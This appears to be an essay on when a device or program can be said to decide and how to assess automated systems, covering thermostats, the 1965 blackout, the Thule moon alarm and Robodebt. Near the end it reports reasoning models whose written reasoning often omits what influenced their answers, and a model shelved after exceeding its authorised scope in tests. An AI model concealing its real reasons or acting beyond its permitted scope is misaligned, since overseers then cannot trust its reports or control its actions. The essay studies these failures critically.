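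In ordinary usage, a decision doesn't require this kind of latitude. If a clerk rejects an application because it arrived a day late, the applicant has received a decision and may be able to appeal against it, even though the rule allowed only one answer. Randomness wouldn't turn rule-following into choice. Lloyd observes that people typically toss a coin when they can't make a decision, and the coin determines the outcome. If fixed laws and chance both ruled out choice, it would be hard to see how human brains could make choices.

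Lloyd also argues that a fixed rule can have results that nobody can foresee by a shortcut. Suppose a method could predict, within some time limit, how any decider would answer a yes-or-no question within the same limit. One could then build a decider that applied the method to itself and gave the opposite answer. The prediction would be wrong, so no such method can exist. Any general method must sometimes take longer than the decider whose answer it predicts. He thinks this helps explain why people feel free, since they can't generally know their decisions without going through the process of making them.

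The proof doesn't support calling the thermostat a decision-maker, because anyone who knows the setting, the temperature and whether the furnace is running can predict its response. Lloyd nevertheless calls it "perhaps the simplest man-made decider". He defines a decider as something that receives the inputs a decision needs, processes them internally and issues the decision. This definition is circular, so it won't persuade someone who doubts that a thermostat's output is a decision, but it does give a reason to locate the process in the device rather than in its owner.

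### What a thermostat might believe

The computer scientist John McCarthy went further in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), arguing that one can ascribe beliefs even to a thermostat, such as that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. He didn't think it was necessary to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand how it works. But a simple machine is a good place to try out a definition of belief before applying it to machines that are harder to understand.

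In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle rejected the idea that a thermostat has beliefs. He argued that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs while thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't, so a theory that gives a thermostat beliefs is false. People's beliefs can be firm or hesitant, rational or superstitious, and he saw nothing like this in a thermostat. He also imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word. If following rules doesn't give the man understanding, Searle argued, it can't give a machine understanding either.

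Searle's argument applies most directly to the broad sense of deciding, because one might think that weighing options requires understanding them. It is a weaker objection to the narrow sense, because one can say that a vending machine selects the chocolate bar that matches the button without attributing beliefs to the machine.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asks instead when it is useful to predict something's behaviour by describing it as having beliefs and desires, which he calls taking the intentional stance. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) report in *Agents and Devices* that he describes the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can support this stance. They explain that a thermostat can be described about equally simply by a rule for reacting ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") or by a goal ("keep the temperature close to the setting").

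A falling stone is different, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, while Newton's laws predict the path directly. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is at the other extreme. A mechanical description of the network would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but its goal of winning takes only a few words to state. Yet the network can play well just by reacting to the position on the board, without searching ahead. It can therefore be much more natural to say that a purely reactive system makes choices than to say that a thermostat does.

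Dennett and Searle disagree about what would justify saying that a device makes decisions. For Dennett, it is enough that we can successfully predict what the device does by treating it as a decision-maker, so a thermostat is a marginal case and AlphaGo a clear one. Searle requires a further fact about what the machine understands, so successful prediction can't settle either case.

### Three formal tests

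Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison of descriptions into a calculation. They define a device by its mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues. An observer gives the two kinds of explanation equal odds at first, then updates them with Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

Each M is the probability of the observed behaviour, averaged over all explanations of one kind. In one version, an explanation that takes b bits to write down gets a weight of 2^−b, so shorter explanations count for more. If a rule and a goal predict a thermostat's behaviour equally well and are equally long, the probability that it is an agent is 50%. If the goal were 10 bits shorter, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 in favour of an agent.

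For their experiments, they used a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent explanation assumes that the triangle is heading for one of the balloons, perhaps with some mistakes. The device explanation assumes that its last step and the contents of the next cell determine each move. Suppose the triangle is already moving towards the red balloon, and takes ten more steps in a straight line across empty cells. Their basic formulas give the following approximate values:

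M_device = 6 / (11 × 12 × 13) ≈ 0.0035

M_agent = 1/4 × 1/11 ≈ 0.0227

The probability of an agent is then about 87%. The device explanation does worse because it must allow for any of four moves in that situation, while a single goal predicts all ten steps. But a ball rolling along the same line would get the same score. If the ball rolled ten steps past the red balloon, with no other balloon ahead, its score would drop almost to zero. The result therefore depends on how much behaviour the observer has seen and on what the observer already knows, as Orseau and colleagues accept.

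Rakow formalises her distinction between autonomous systems, which act on their beliefs, and automatic ones, which follow an engineer's rules. She represents a belief as a set of possible worlds, each with a past, a present and an expected future, and calls a decision autonomous if the best strategy within those worlds would lead to the same action. The beliefs may not favour a single action. For example, if a car believes the nearest filling station could be on the left or the right, turning left is best in one possible world and turning right in the other.

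By Rakow's test, a thermostat makes automatic decisions, because it has no expected future in which to compare heating with not heating. But if one followed McCarthy in crediting it with the belief that the room is too cold, and also credited it with the belief that the furnace would warm the room, then starting the furnace would be the best action according to its beliefs, and the decision would seem to be autonomous. The test therefore can't resolve the dispute about beliefs, since applying it requires knowing which beliefs a system has, but Rakow calls the result a decision in either case.

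Artificial intelligence textbooks tend to use "agent" more broadly. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) uses a classification by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig in which a thermostat is a very simple type of agent. More sophisticated types include a robot taxi that looks for a route that arrives on time, and one that also weighs cost and comfort. The paper sets aside the "broad and metaphorical" sense in which a thermostat is agent-like, because it is about the kind of agency that people have.

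Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, denies that a thermostat is an agent. In his theory, an agent must have lasting intentions, perceive its situation, appraise how much the situation matters, select its behaviour within constraints and revise that behaviour after feedback. He developed the theory at a company, Wyrde AI, with personal assistants in mind, and reports no experiments.

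The thermostat fails the requirement of appraisal. To meet it, a system has to interpret its current input using other information it stores, such as a memory or a model of its user, and weigh how much the situation matters instead of applying a fixed test. The thermostat stores its setting but only compares the temperature with it. Dias Ferreira therefore classifies it as a "delegated system", which has someone's authorisation but lacks the organisation of an agent.

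A messaging program that interrupts a meeting whenever a message comes from someone the user has marked as important meets only the first part of the requirement. It draws on what it has stored about the user, but it applies a fixed condition. A thermostat that weighed the family's comfort against tomorrow's weather and the price of electricity might meet both parts, even if it controlled the same furnace as an ordinary one.

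Requiring appraisal makes sense for an assistant that has to know when to interrupt, but it is a poor guide to which systems make decisions about people. A program that stops a benefit whenever someone's recorded income exceeds a limit only compares a value with a threshold, as a thermostat does. The program would not be an agent on this account, but the claimant would still lose the money. Dias Ferreira doesn't deny this, since he accepts that a system can act without being an agent.

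### Fuses, mousetraps and rolling stones

The working definition avoids the question of belief, but its three conditions may be too broad. Five simple cases show where it needs to be narrowed.

| Case | Tells situations apart | Acts | No person in the individual case | Somebody made or placed it to respond this way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuse | Yes: normal or excessive current | Yes: it cuts the circuit | Yes | Yes |
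| Mousetrap | Yes: pressure on the trigger or none | Yes: the bar snaps down | Yes | Yes |
| Landmine | Yes: a heavy or a light load | Yes: it explodes | Yes | Yes |
| Coin toss | No: the result ignores the question | No: somebody has to follow the result | No: somebody tosses it and applies the result | No |
| Rolling stone | Yes, in a sense: a steep or a gentle slope | Yes: it may block a road | Yes | No |

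A fuse contains a thin wire that melts when the current is too high for too long. The same piece of metal serves as sensor, rule and switch. An electronic circuit breaker does the same job with a sensor and a program, and the working definition gives no reason to treat a fuse differently, though it may sound odd to call melting a decision. A fuse works only once, but the three conditions don't require repeated use.

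The mousetrap and the landmine qualify too, though both tell situations apart very crudely. A mousetrap can't distinguish a mouse from a finger. A landmine responds to weight, so either a child or a soldier can set it off. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, and a device can discriminate in the engineer's sense while being completely unable to make that distinction.

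The coin toss fails all three conditions, although Moor allows that people can use a coin to make decisions in the narrow sense. Connecting a random number generator to a gate would remove the person from each case and make the output an action. But the gate would open or stay shut regardless of who was waiting, so the device would still not tell situations apart.

The rolling stone is the most troublesome case. It stays put on a gentle slope and rolls on a steep one, it can crush a fence, and no person takes part. Read literally, the three conditions include it, along with rivers and avalanches. The words "device or program" in the working definition suggest the missing requirement, a designed function. Somebody must have made, trained or installed the thing to respond differently to different situations.

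With this addition, whether an object qualifies depends on its history as well as its physical properties. If a farmer balanced a boulder so that it would roll across a path when an intruder stepped on a plank, the boulder would qualify as part of a trap, but it would not if a landslide had left it in the same position. Similarly, an ordinary cable may melt under too much current as a fuse does, but only the fuse was installed for that purpose.

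A designed function also explains how a device can make a mistake. A thermostat that starts the furnace in a hot room has made a mistake, because its function is to start it in a cold one. A stone has no designed function, so it can't roll wrongly. If a smoke alarm had no function, it would still sound at some particle levels and not at others, but none of its alarms would be correct or false.

The function has to belong to the system as a whole, not to each of its responses. Suppose a programming error makes a program for checking applications reject everyone with a hyphen in their name. Nobody designed it to respond to hyphens, but those applicants were still rejected automatically. A definition that required a designer to have intended every response would exclude many of the errors that most need attention.

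### Human direction and responsibility

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, accepts that self-driving cars and military robots are agents, but argues that they generally don't act independently. The simplest agent in his account is a robot that looks for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket. It pursues a goal based on representations of its surroundings. A self-driving car also follows traffic rules, and somebody can stop it, take over or update its software. It lacks responsible agency because it can't discuss criticism of its driving or defend what it did.

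He compares the car to a small child whose parent tells her to rake leaves and watches her do it. The child does most of the work, but the parent set the goal and can step in, so he calls this collaborative agency. If the child were playing with her toys on her own initiative, her agency would be individual even with a parent watching. A car doesn't choose to go to the grocery store, so it resembles the child with the rake.

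In Nyholm's view, responsibility follows from these roles. If an adult plans and supervises a bank robbery in which a child holds the gun, the adult is responsible. With machines, the main question is which of the people involved is most responsible. In February 2016 one of Google's cars hit a bus, and the company accepted some of the responsibility. In May a Tesla in Autopilot mode hit a truck that its sensors had missed, killing the man in the Tesla. The company maintained that the customer is always in control. Nyholm suggests asking who can stop the car, whose preferences it follows, who can best observe its behaviour and who understands how it works. He leaves open the harder case of a private owner who chooses the destination while the manufacturer determines how the car drives.

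People can direct a machine in this sense without taking part in the individual case. Engineers who update a car's software after a crash supervise it, as Nyholm uses the word, but they took no part in the braking that failed. His argument therefore shows that people direct the machine, but it does not show that any of them could have prevented a particular accident.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share. The person must have helped cause the outcome and had some control over it, been able to consider the consequences, and acted freely. Several people can each meet these conditions only in part, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation treatment machine gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths.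 The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface and poor investigation of early reports. One operator had learned to ignore the machine's frequent, cryptic error messages. Analysts of the accidents concluded that it was hard to blame any one person.

Alrawashdeh traces responsibility through the chain of decisions. She imagines a young woman who arrives at a hospital with chest pain. A nurse follows the hospital's guidelines, which treat young women as low-risk, and puts her far down the queue. She has a heart attack while she waits. If the guidelines were flawed, the people who wrote them are responsible, because the nurse applied them correctly. The same reasoning would apply if a program sorted the patients.

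She concludes that computers should not make original decisions. In her account, blame is an attitude such as resentment, and it makes sense only towards someone who can grasp moral reasons. She thinks a computer could grasp them only if it were conscious and could feel pain and pleasure. If a computer made an original decision that harmed somebody, the victim would have nobody to hold responsible.

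That last step is open to doubt. Nyholm points out that someone who knowingly uses a dangerous machine that behaves at random can be responsible for the harm, even if they cannot predict or control it. Similarly, a manager who lets a program set a hospital's priorities could be responsible for handing over that choice. But the manager could not explain why the program had put a patient last, so the patient would have lost something that Alrawashdeh cares about.

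Machine learning also makes it harder to distinguish original from derivative decisions. A hospital might train a program on past cases with the sole goal of reducing deaths in the queue. If the program then makes young women with chest pain wait, its ranking is partly derivative, because people chose the goal, and partly original, because nobody decided that these patients should wait. Alrawashdeh would require a person willing to take responsibility for the ranking.

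Nyholm accepts that genuine gaps in responsibility could arise if people lost control of advanced robots. But people can also lose control of very simple devices. Once an army has withdrawn and lost its maps, nobody can switch off the landmines it left behind. Those who laid them may still be responsible, because they chose a weapon they might be unable to recall.

### What depends on the word

Moor argues that people who refuse to call a computer's output a decision will tend to underestimate its effect on society, because "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control". For example, the Home Office's defence of its visa tool drew attention away from the control over scrutiny that the department had given to a program.

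Saying that a computer decides can also hide the people who gave it that power. An official who tells a claimant that "the computer decided" may be right that no person looked at the file, but the agency chose to let the computer decide and can reverse that choice.

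## Why the decision structure matters for assessing a system

An agency that lets a computer decide needs some reason to think it will decide well. The agency can look at how often the system has been right and at its decision structure, meaning the features it takes in, how it maps them to responses, and where people take part. Thompson argued that no test could justify letting a special-purpose system make complex and consequential decisions alone, because the designers may have left out a feature that matters and the testers are likely to leave it out too. Moor had argued six years earlier that a good enough record can justify trust even if nobody examines how the system works.

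### Why people trust a thermostat

Thompson starts from how society empowers people to decide alone on matters that seriously affect others. Doctors, pilots and judges first go through training and evaluation, and he asks what a similar process for machines would have to establish.

He gives three reasons why people are content to let a thermostat act alone. A failure has minor consequences, perhaps a cold evening or a higher fuel bill. Anyone can check the mechanism by turning the dial and listening for the click. And temperature is almost always the only feature that matters when deciding whether the furnace should be on.

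The word "almost" covers cases the thermostat can't take into account, such as a gas leak, when the furnace should stay off however cold the room is. Such cases are rare, and people can list most of them in a few minutes, which nobody could do for a system that diagnoses disease or judges whether a country is under attack.

### What a simulated test leaves out

Engineers can test a system in real use or in a simulation. Thompson points out that a realistic test is impossible if a failure would be intolerable or if nobody can create the situation. For example, nobody can stage a nuclear attack to find out whether a warning system recognises it. According to Borning, as far as the public knew in 1987, the American and Soviet command systems had never operated with both sides on high alert, and the United States had never called the highest-level conference in its warning procedure.

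A simulation avoids the danger, but somebody has to write its test cases. Suppose the specification for a warning system describes objects by their position, speed and direction. A tester generates 10,000 combinations, some typical of missiles and some of meteors, and the system classifies them all correctly. This is good evidence that the program follows its specification, but no evidence that position, speed and direction are enough to tell missiles from meteors, because her cases don't differ in anything else. In Thompson's words, the test "necessarily recapitulates the categorisation" behind the specification. A mathematical proof that the program is correct has the same limit.

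"Necessarily" is a little too strong. Tests could reveal a missing feature if a separate team wrote them without reading the specification, or if engineers replayed recordings from real sensors, which contain whatever was in the sky. But the separate team would probably share many of the designers' assumptions, and a recording contains only what happened while it was being made.

Tests are much better at finding the opposite kind of fault, in which a device doesn't follow its specification. In June 1980, screens at the US Strategic Air Command showed incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. Borning traces the alarm to a failed chip in a computer that passed messages between command posts. To test the links, the computer constantly sent filler messages that had the same form as real warnings but gave the number of missiles as zero. The failed chip replaced the zeros with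 random digits. Standard error-checking could have caught this, but the designers hadn't used any. Officers cancelled the alert after 3 minutes and 12 seconds, partly because the command posts were receiving different information and the numbers followed no logical pattern.

### A setting that the load outgrew

Thompson mentions two systems that worked as specified but still gave the wrong answer, and official reports show how this happened in each case. One was the equipment that caused the blackout of 9 November 1965 in the north-eastern United States and Ontario.

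A protective relay disconnects a power line when it detects a fault such as a short circuit. At a hydroelectric plant on the Canadian side of the Niagara River, backup relays protected five lines that carried power north towards Toronto. The Federal Power Commission (1965), the American regulator that investigated the blackout, found that in January 1963 the Ontario utility had set one of these relays to disconnect its line at about 375 megawatts. The line could carry considerably more, but the relay also had to detect distant faults, which required a low setting. The normal load in 1963 was far below 375 megawatts.

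By late 1965, breakdowns at another Ontario plant had increased imports from the United States, and winter demand was rising. The average flow on one line reached 356 megawatts. At 5.16 p.m. an ordinary fluctuation raised the flow to the relay's setting, and the relay disconnected the line. Its load moved to the other four lines. If all five had been carrying 356 megawatts, each remaining line would now have carried 445, well above the setting. All four disconnected within about two and a half seconds. About 1,500 megawatts that had supplied the Toronto area then surged south and east into New York State, where the network broke apart. The blackout affected about 30 million people, some for more than half a day.

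The relay treated high power flow as a sign of a fault. That worked in 1963, when nothing else was likely to push the flow so high, but it stopped working as demand grew and the setting stayed the same. The utility's operators were best placed to notice this, but according to the utility they didn't know about the 375-megawatt setting.

The Federal Power Commission also compared how two power plants had prepared for what followed. The designers of an American plant on the St. Lawrence River had considered that it might lose its lines to Canada and arranged for some generators to disconnect automatically if the network broke up. Five of its 16 generators did so, and the plant kept supplying nearby factories. At Niagara, nobody had anticipated losing all five northern lines at once.

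### A feature that nobody listed

The other case is the false missile warning from Thule in Greenland on 5 October 1960. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a formerly secret study for the US Air Defense Command, the planners required in 1957 that the radar network reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena. They had therefore considered natural causes of error, but Ray's summary of the requirement doesn't mention the moon.

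Thule reached its first operational status on 1 October. Four days later, the rising moon set off a level-five alarm, then the highest level, at the command centre in Colorado. A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds, by which time the radar may have sent many more pulses. It can then match the echo to a later pulse and calculate a distance much shorter than the real one.

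Accounts differ about how alarming the incident was. Borning writes that the system reported a massive attack with 99.9% certainty. Ray gives the alarm level but no such figure. He says staff treated the alarm as false because the system produced none of the predictions it was supposed to make of where missiles would land. Other accounts allow 15 to 20 minutes for checking the warning, but this may be a confusion, since Ray mentions 20 minutes only as the time before the moon reached the radar's upper beam. Ray's version is more credible because he worked from the air force's own records, though as an official historian he may have had reasons to describe the response as calm.

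Engineers then stopped echoes from the moon from reaching the computer. More false alarms followed, caused by vehicles near the antennas, equipment used to maintain the receivers, and satellites and their fragments. The engineers removed each known cause in turn, but they could not tell from these repairs whether others remained.

### A feature left out to save work

The benefits covered by Australia's Robodebt scheme depended on a person's income in each fortnight. The scheme's designers could hardly have overlooked this, yet the scheme could calculate debts without fortnightly figures. The tax office held employers' reports of pay over longer periods, often a whole year. If a report didn't match what someone had declared while on benefits, and the person didn't supply fortnightly details, the scheme spread the reported income evenly over the period and calculated a debt from the average.

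Take a simplified benefit of $550 a fortnight. A recipient can earn $100 a fortnight without losing anything, and loses 50 cents for every further dollar. A woman works for the first half of the year at $2,000 a fortnight, loses her job, and claims the full benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights. She owes nothing. But her yearly income of $26,000, spread over 26 fortnights, comes to $1,000 each. At that income, the program gives her an entitlement of

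550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $100.

It calculates that the agency overpaid her by $450 in each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,850 altogether. The table compares her with a man who earned $1,000 every fortnight and hid it while claiming the full benefit.

| Claimant | Earned per fortnight before claiming | Earned per fortnight while claiming | Income for the year | Debt the program calculates | Debt actually owed |
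|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | $2,000 | $0 | $26,000 | $5,850 | $0 |
| Man | $1,000 | $1,000 | $26,000 | $5,850 | $5,850 |

The program has the same two facts about both people, their yearly income and the benefit they received, so it has to send both the same demand. Its arithmetic is correct in each case, so a test of the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong.

This case fits Thompson's explanation less well than the moon case does. The benefit rules referred to fortnights, so the feature the system lacked was written in the rules. Government lawyers had also warned in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging might not be lawful without new legislation. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019 and later repaid hundreds of millions of dollars. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal. An assessor therefore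 has to look for features that the designers knew about but found too expensive to collect, as well as those nobody thought of.

### What a record can establish

Moor would judge a computer's competence mainly by its performance, and he distinguishes clear standards from fuzzy ones. Under clear standards, anyone can classify a decision as correct or incorrect. If someone regularly picks winning horses, it hardly matters whether he can explain how. When standards are fuzzy, it is hard to say which decisions were correct. Nobody can count how many of a professor's grades were right, but an assessor can ask why she gave a particular essay a B. The fuzzier the standard, the more an assessor needs justifications as well as a record of past decisions.

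His example of a program that could justify itself is MYCIN, which used more than 200 rules to advise doctors on antibiotics in the 1970s. It could explain why it needed a particular fact and which rules had led to its conclusion. In a preliminary evaluation, experts accepted 75% of its recommendations. That figure is an imperfect measure because experts also disagree among themselves, but a doctor could still examine the reasoning behind each recommendation.

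Moor accepts that studying a program's internal workings is useful in practice, since a program that generally performs well can still contain hidden errors. But he thinks it is unnecessary in principle, because people judge one another to be competent without looking inside anyone's head.

A record of real cases has a large advantage over a simulated test because nobody has to list the relevant features beforehand. A radar that operates for a month will encounter a moonrise whether or not its designers thought of one. Moor's approach therefore works well for a system that handles many cases and whose mistakes do little harm and are soon discovered. Software that reads postcodes on letters is a good example, because misdirected letters tend to come back.

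A system is harder to assess if nobody finds out which of its decisions were wrong. Whether someone owes money to a benefits agency is a fairly clear question, but the agency can't answer it without payslips. Many people don't challenge a debt because they can't find old payslips or assume that the government must be right. If the agency counts those debts as correct without checking whether the money is owed, its record will look excellent even if some of them are wrong.

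A computer's track record can also be for the wrong task. Moor imagines a company that announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer has only identified the 20% of employees with the least seniority. The computer may never have made a mistake about seniority, but that has no bearing on whether the company should lay anyone off. Moor therefore wants people to ask first what a computer's supposed competence consists of.

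### How many trials are enough

Thompson thought that people could safely empower a special-purpose system only if a simulation could test it exhaustively. Few systems are simple enough for that, because each extra yes-or-no input doubles the number of combinations to test. With 20 inputs, there are 2^20 combinations, or about a million, and a computer that checked a million a second would finish in about one second. With 60 inputs, there are 2^60, or about 10^18, and the same computer would need more than 36,000 years. Even a complete test would cover only the inputs on the list, so it would miss any failure caused by something left off it, such as the moon.

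For larger systems, testers have to rely on samples. If a system fails in a proportion p of cases, the probability that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, one sets this equal to 0.05. For large n the solution is approximately

p ≈ 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures that rate would mean in a million cases |
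|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001% | 1 |

If a system completes 1,000 trials without an error, an agency with a million claimants still can't rule out about 3,000 mistakes with 95% confidence. For systems that must almost never fail, collecting enough trials is impractical. To show with the same confidence that a launch-on-warning system would start a war by mistake no more than once in 1,000 years, its operators would need about 3,000 years without an error.

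The radar at Thule had been operational for four days when the moon rose. Four days without a false alarm put a 95% upper limit of 53% on the daily chance of one, so they couldn't have ruled out a false alarm every other day. The relay at Niagara had a longer history. But even if it had worked without a false trip since its new setting in January 1963, a little over 1,000 days, that record couldn't have ruled out about one false trip a year.

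Even this limit assumes that conditions stay the same. The line carried less power in the relay's early days than it did later, so two quiet years were weak evidence about the third. The choice of trials also matters. If testers tried the averaging program on 3,000 people with steady incomes, they would find no errors and might conclude that it failed at most once in 1,000 cases. That would be true for people with steady incomes, but the program was certain to fail for the woman who lost her job halfway through the year.

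### Choosing what a system takes in

Lundgren (2021), in *Ethical machine decisions and the input-selection problem*, argues that whether to add a missing feature is itself an ethical choice, because inputs have drawbacks as well as benefits.

He imagines a machine that reasons perfectly about right and wrong. Three factors, A, B and C, can matter in any situation, but the machine can take in only A and B. If two situations differ only in C, it treats them alike even when C makes them ethically different. It can also treat two situations differently because their A and B differ, even though the situations are ethically equivalent once C is included. Better reasoning can't solve either problem. In the Robodebt example, A is the yearly income, B is the benefit paid, and C is when the person earned the money.

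To illustrate the possible drawbacks of adding C, Lundgren borrows an example from the debate about driverless cars, in which a car that can't avoid a crash ought to treat a grandmother differently from other adults. A camera can estimate someone's age and sex, but some grandmothers are young and many old women have no grandchildren. Facial recognition linked to a database could identify grandmothers more accurately, but it would also make every car part of a mass surveillance system. Most people would surely think a slightly better decision in a rare accident doesn't justify that.

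Less dramatic inputs can cause problems too. Apparently harmless data can reveal private facts, as when researchers predicted people's politics and sexuality from what they had "liked" on Facebook. Extra inputs also tend to make a model larger and harder to explain, which matters to anyone who wants to appeal against its result. They take time to process as well, so using more of them in a car might produce a better decision, but too late for the car to brake.

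Lundgren concludes that designers should ask how much uncertainty is acceptable in a given use and what is worth giving up to reduce it. They can't settle the ethics by imagining a machine that knows everything and leaving the rest to engineers. How fast a car should drive, for example, depends partly on how reliably it can recognise a pedestrian. His framework doesn't specify how much privacy to give up for greater accuracy, so two assessors could follow it and disagree.

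The example of the car's speed suggests that another way to handle a missing input is to have the system do less. Using only the woman's yearly income of $26,000 and her 13 fortnights of benefit, a program can't calculate what she owes, but it can calculate the possible range. If she earned nothing while claiming, she owes nothing. If she earned all $26,000 while claiming, she was entitled to no benefit and owes 13 × $550, or $7,150. If the program reported "between $0 and $7,150", a caseworker would know that the file needs payslips. Robodebt instead produced a single number and sent out a demand.

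Using fortnightly payslips would have required more work and given the agency more personal data. The scheme asked claimants to find the payslips, which moved much of this work to people who often had less time and fewer records than their former employers. The choice of inputs therefore also determined who had to supply the missing one.

### Does a consequential task need general intelligence?

Thompson concluded that safely automating any sufficiently complex task with an appreciable effect on people requires at least "quasi-human general intelligence". By this he meant the ability to take into account a feature that is normally irrelevant.

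Taken literally, this requirement is too strict. A traffic signal's conflict monitor prevents serious crashes without any general intelligence. Thompson relaxes the requirement in a footnote, which weighs the probability of failure against the harm it would cause. He thought the benefits of automating the power grid were probably worth the risk, since a blackout causes great inconvenience but few deaths, but he considered the risk of launch on warning intolerable. His argument is therefore most persuasive for tasks where nobody can list the relevant features and a mistake would be disastrous.

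General intelligence doesn't guarantee a good decision in such cases either. In 1965 New York City's utility lost power about 12 minutes after the first relay tripped. Its operator had full authority to cut off some districts or disconnect neighbouring systems. Under the guidelines, he had to keep the systems connected if at all possible but could open an overloaded link, and he had no instructions on when to do so. The Federal Power Commission thought cutting off some districts in time would probably have prevented a citywide blackout.

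People can also find a pattern where there is none. One night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis, US commanders in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Russian fleet on the move. According to Borning, a general feared that these events might trigger NATO's plan for a nuclear attack. The supposed jets were swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had mechanical trouble and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

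Machines that can weigh unlisted features seemed very distant in 1985, but by 2026 they were in ordinary use. A large language model given the woman's whole file might detect a letter about her redundancy and generate a request for payslips, without being told to look for such a letter. It therefore has some of the ability that Thompson required. However, if the file people give it contains only a yearly total, the model can flag that the timing matters but can't work out what the timing was.

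Language models are much harder to assess than the averaging program. Anyone who reads the averaging rule can construct the two claimants in the table and see the problem. A language model, like the neural network in the smoke detector, has no readable rule. Its explanations are a poor substitute because, unlike MYCIN's, they don't come from rules it used. The model generates them as more text, which may not match what produced the answer.

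Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. They added hints to questions and selected the cases in which a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Those models are old, and newer ones may disclose more or less. But the result is a problem for Moor, who wanted justifications where a record can't settle the matter, because a model could give a claimant an excellent reason that had nothing to do with its decision. An assessor can partly avoid this problem by changing one fact in a file, such as the claimant's nationality, and seeing whether the answer changes.

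A system with general ability can find considerations nobody listed, so it may also find actions nobody meant to allow. Narrow devices don't carry this risk. A thermostat can start the furnace at the wrong time, but it can't decide to do something else. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

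The tests were still useful, because one clear failure can be reason enough to stop a release. A clean result would have been much weaker evidence. If a model stays within its limits in 3,000 independent tasks, it might still exceed them in one task out of 1,000, and users can give a popular model millions of tasks a day. A new version may also behave differently, so we can't assume the old results apply to it.

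Thompson foresaw part of this difficulty. He called it a paradox that complex tasks require general intelligence but no reliable test can show that a machine has it, because nobody can write a standard test for how it will handle the unexpected. Society hardly tests people for it either. Medical schools examine students' medical knowledge and mostly take their common sense for granted. Thompson thought the only test worth trusting was whether a machine could pass as human in ordinary life, not just in conversation, and that a machine acting as a judge should also have a sense of responsibility. People assume common sense in one another because they are alike, but a machine that passes as human may still be very different inside, so it might fail in ways that no person would.

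Thompson observed in a 2000 paper that society trains, certifies and often reassesses people, and tests machines against explicit standards, but that software at the time was subject to little regulation of either kind. Regular reassessment seems worthwhile for AI models too, because their makers keep changing them and users keep giving them new tasks.

### Questions for an assessor

The table lists these considerations as questions, with answers for a room thermostat and for a benefits program that raises debts from averaged income. The last question comes from Moor, who thought computers should never decide people's basic goals and values.

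| Question | Thermostat | Benefits program |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if nobody steps in? | The furnace starts or stops | Someone receives a demand for money |
| What is it competent to do? | Keep a room near a set temperature | Calculate what people would owe if their income were steady |
| Which features does it take in? | The temperature at one spot, and whether the furnace is running | Yearly income and benefit paid |
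| Can two cases look the same to it but need different responses? | Rarely, as when there is a gas leak | Often, because many claimants have uneven incomes |
| What might have changed since someone chose the rule? | The owner's habits or the furniture around the sensor | The number of people in casual or seasonal work |
| Who would notice a mistake, and what would it cost? | The owner, usually within hours, for a cold evening | The claimant, perhaps years later, for thousands of dollars |
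| How good is its record, and who scored it? | Very good, according to the people who live with it | Unknown until someone compares a sample with payslips |
| Can anyone find the real reason for a result? | Yes, by comparing the temperature with the dial | Yes, if the agency shows the calculation |
| Who can add a missing fact before the result takes effect? | Anyone at home | The claimant, if she gets enough time and still has the payslips |
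| Why use a machine here? | Nobody wants to tend a furnace all day | It saves the agency the work of collecting payslips |

These answers don't add up to a score, since one bad answer can outweigh several good ones. The benefits program does well on the question about reasons, because its rule is a simple division that anyone can follow. But it fails on the fourth question, and being easy to explain doesn't make the debts it calculates more accurate.

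The fourth question is also among the easiest to answer. With a written rule, an assessor can test just two invented claimants on paper and find the fault before anyone writes the program. If the agency used a language model instead, she would have to run it on many pairs of files that differed in one fact, and repeat the test whenever the model changed.
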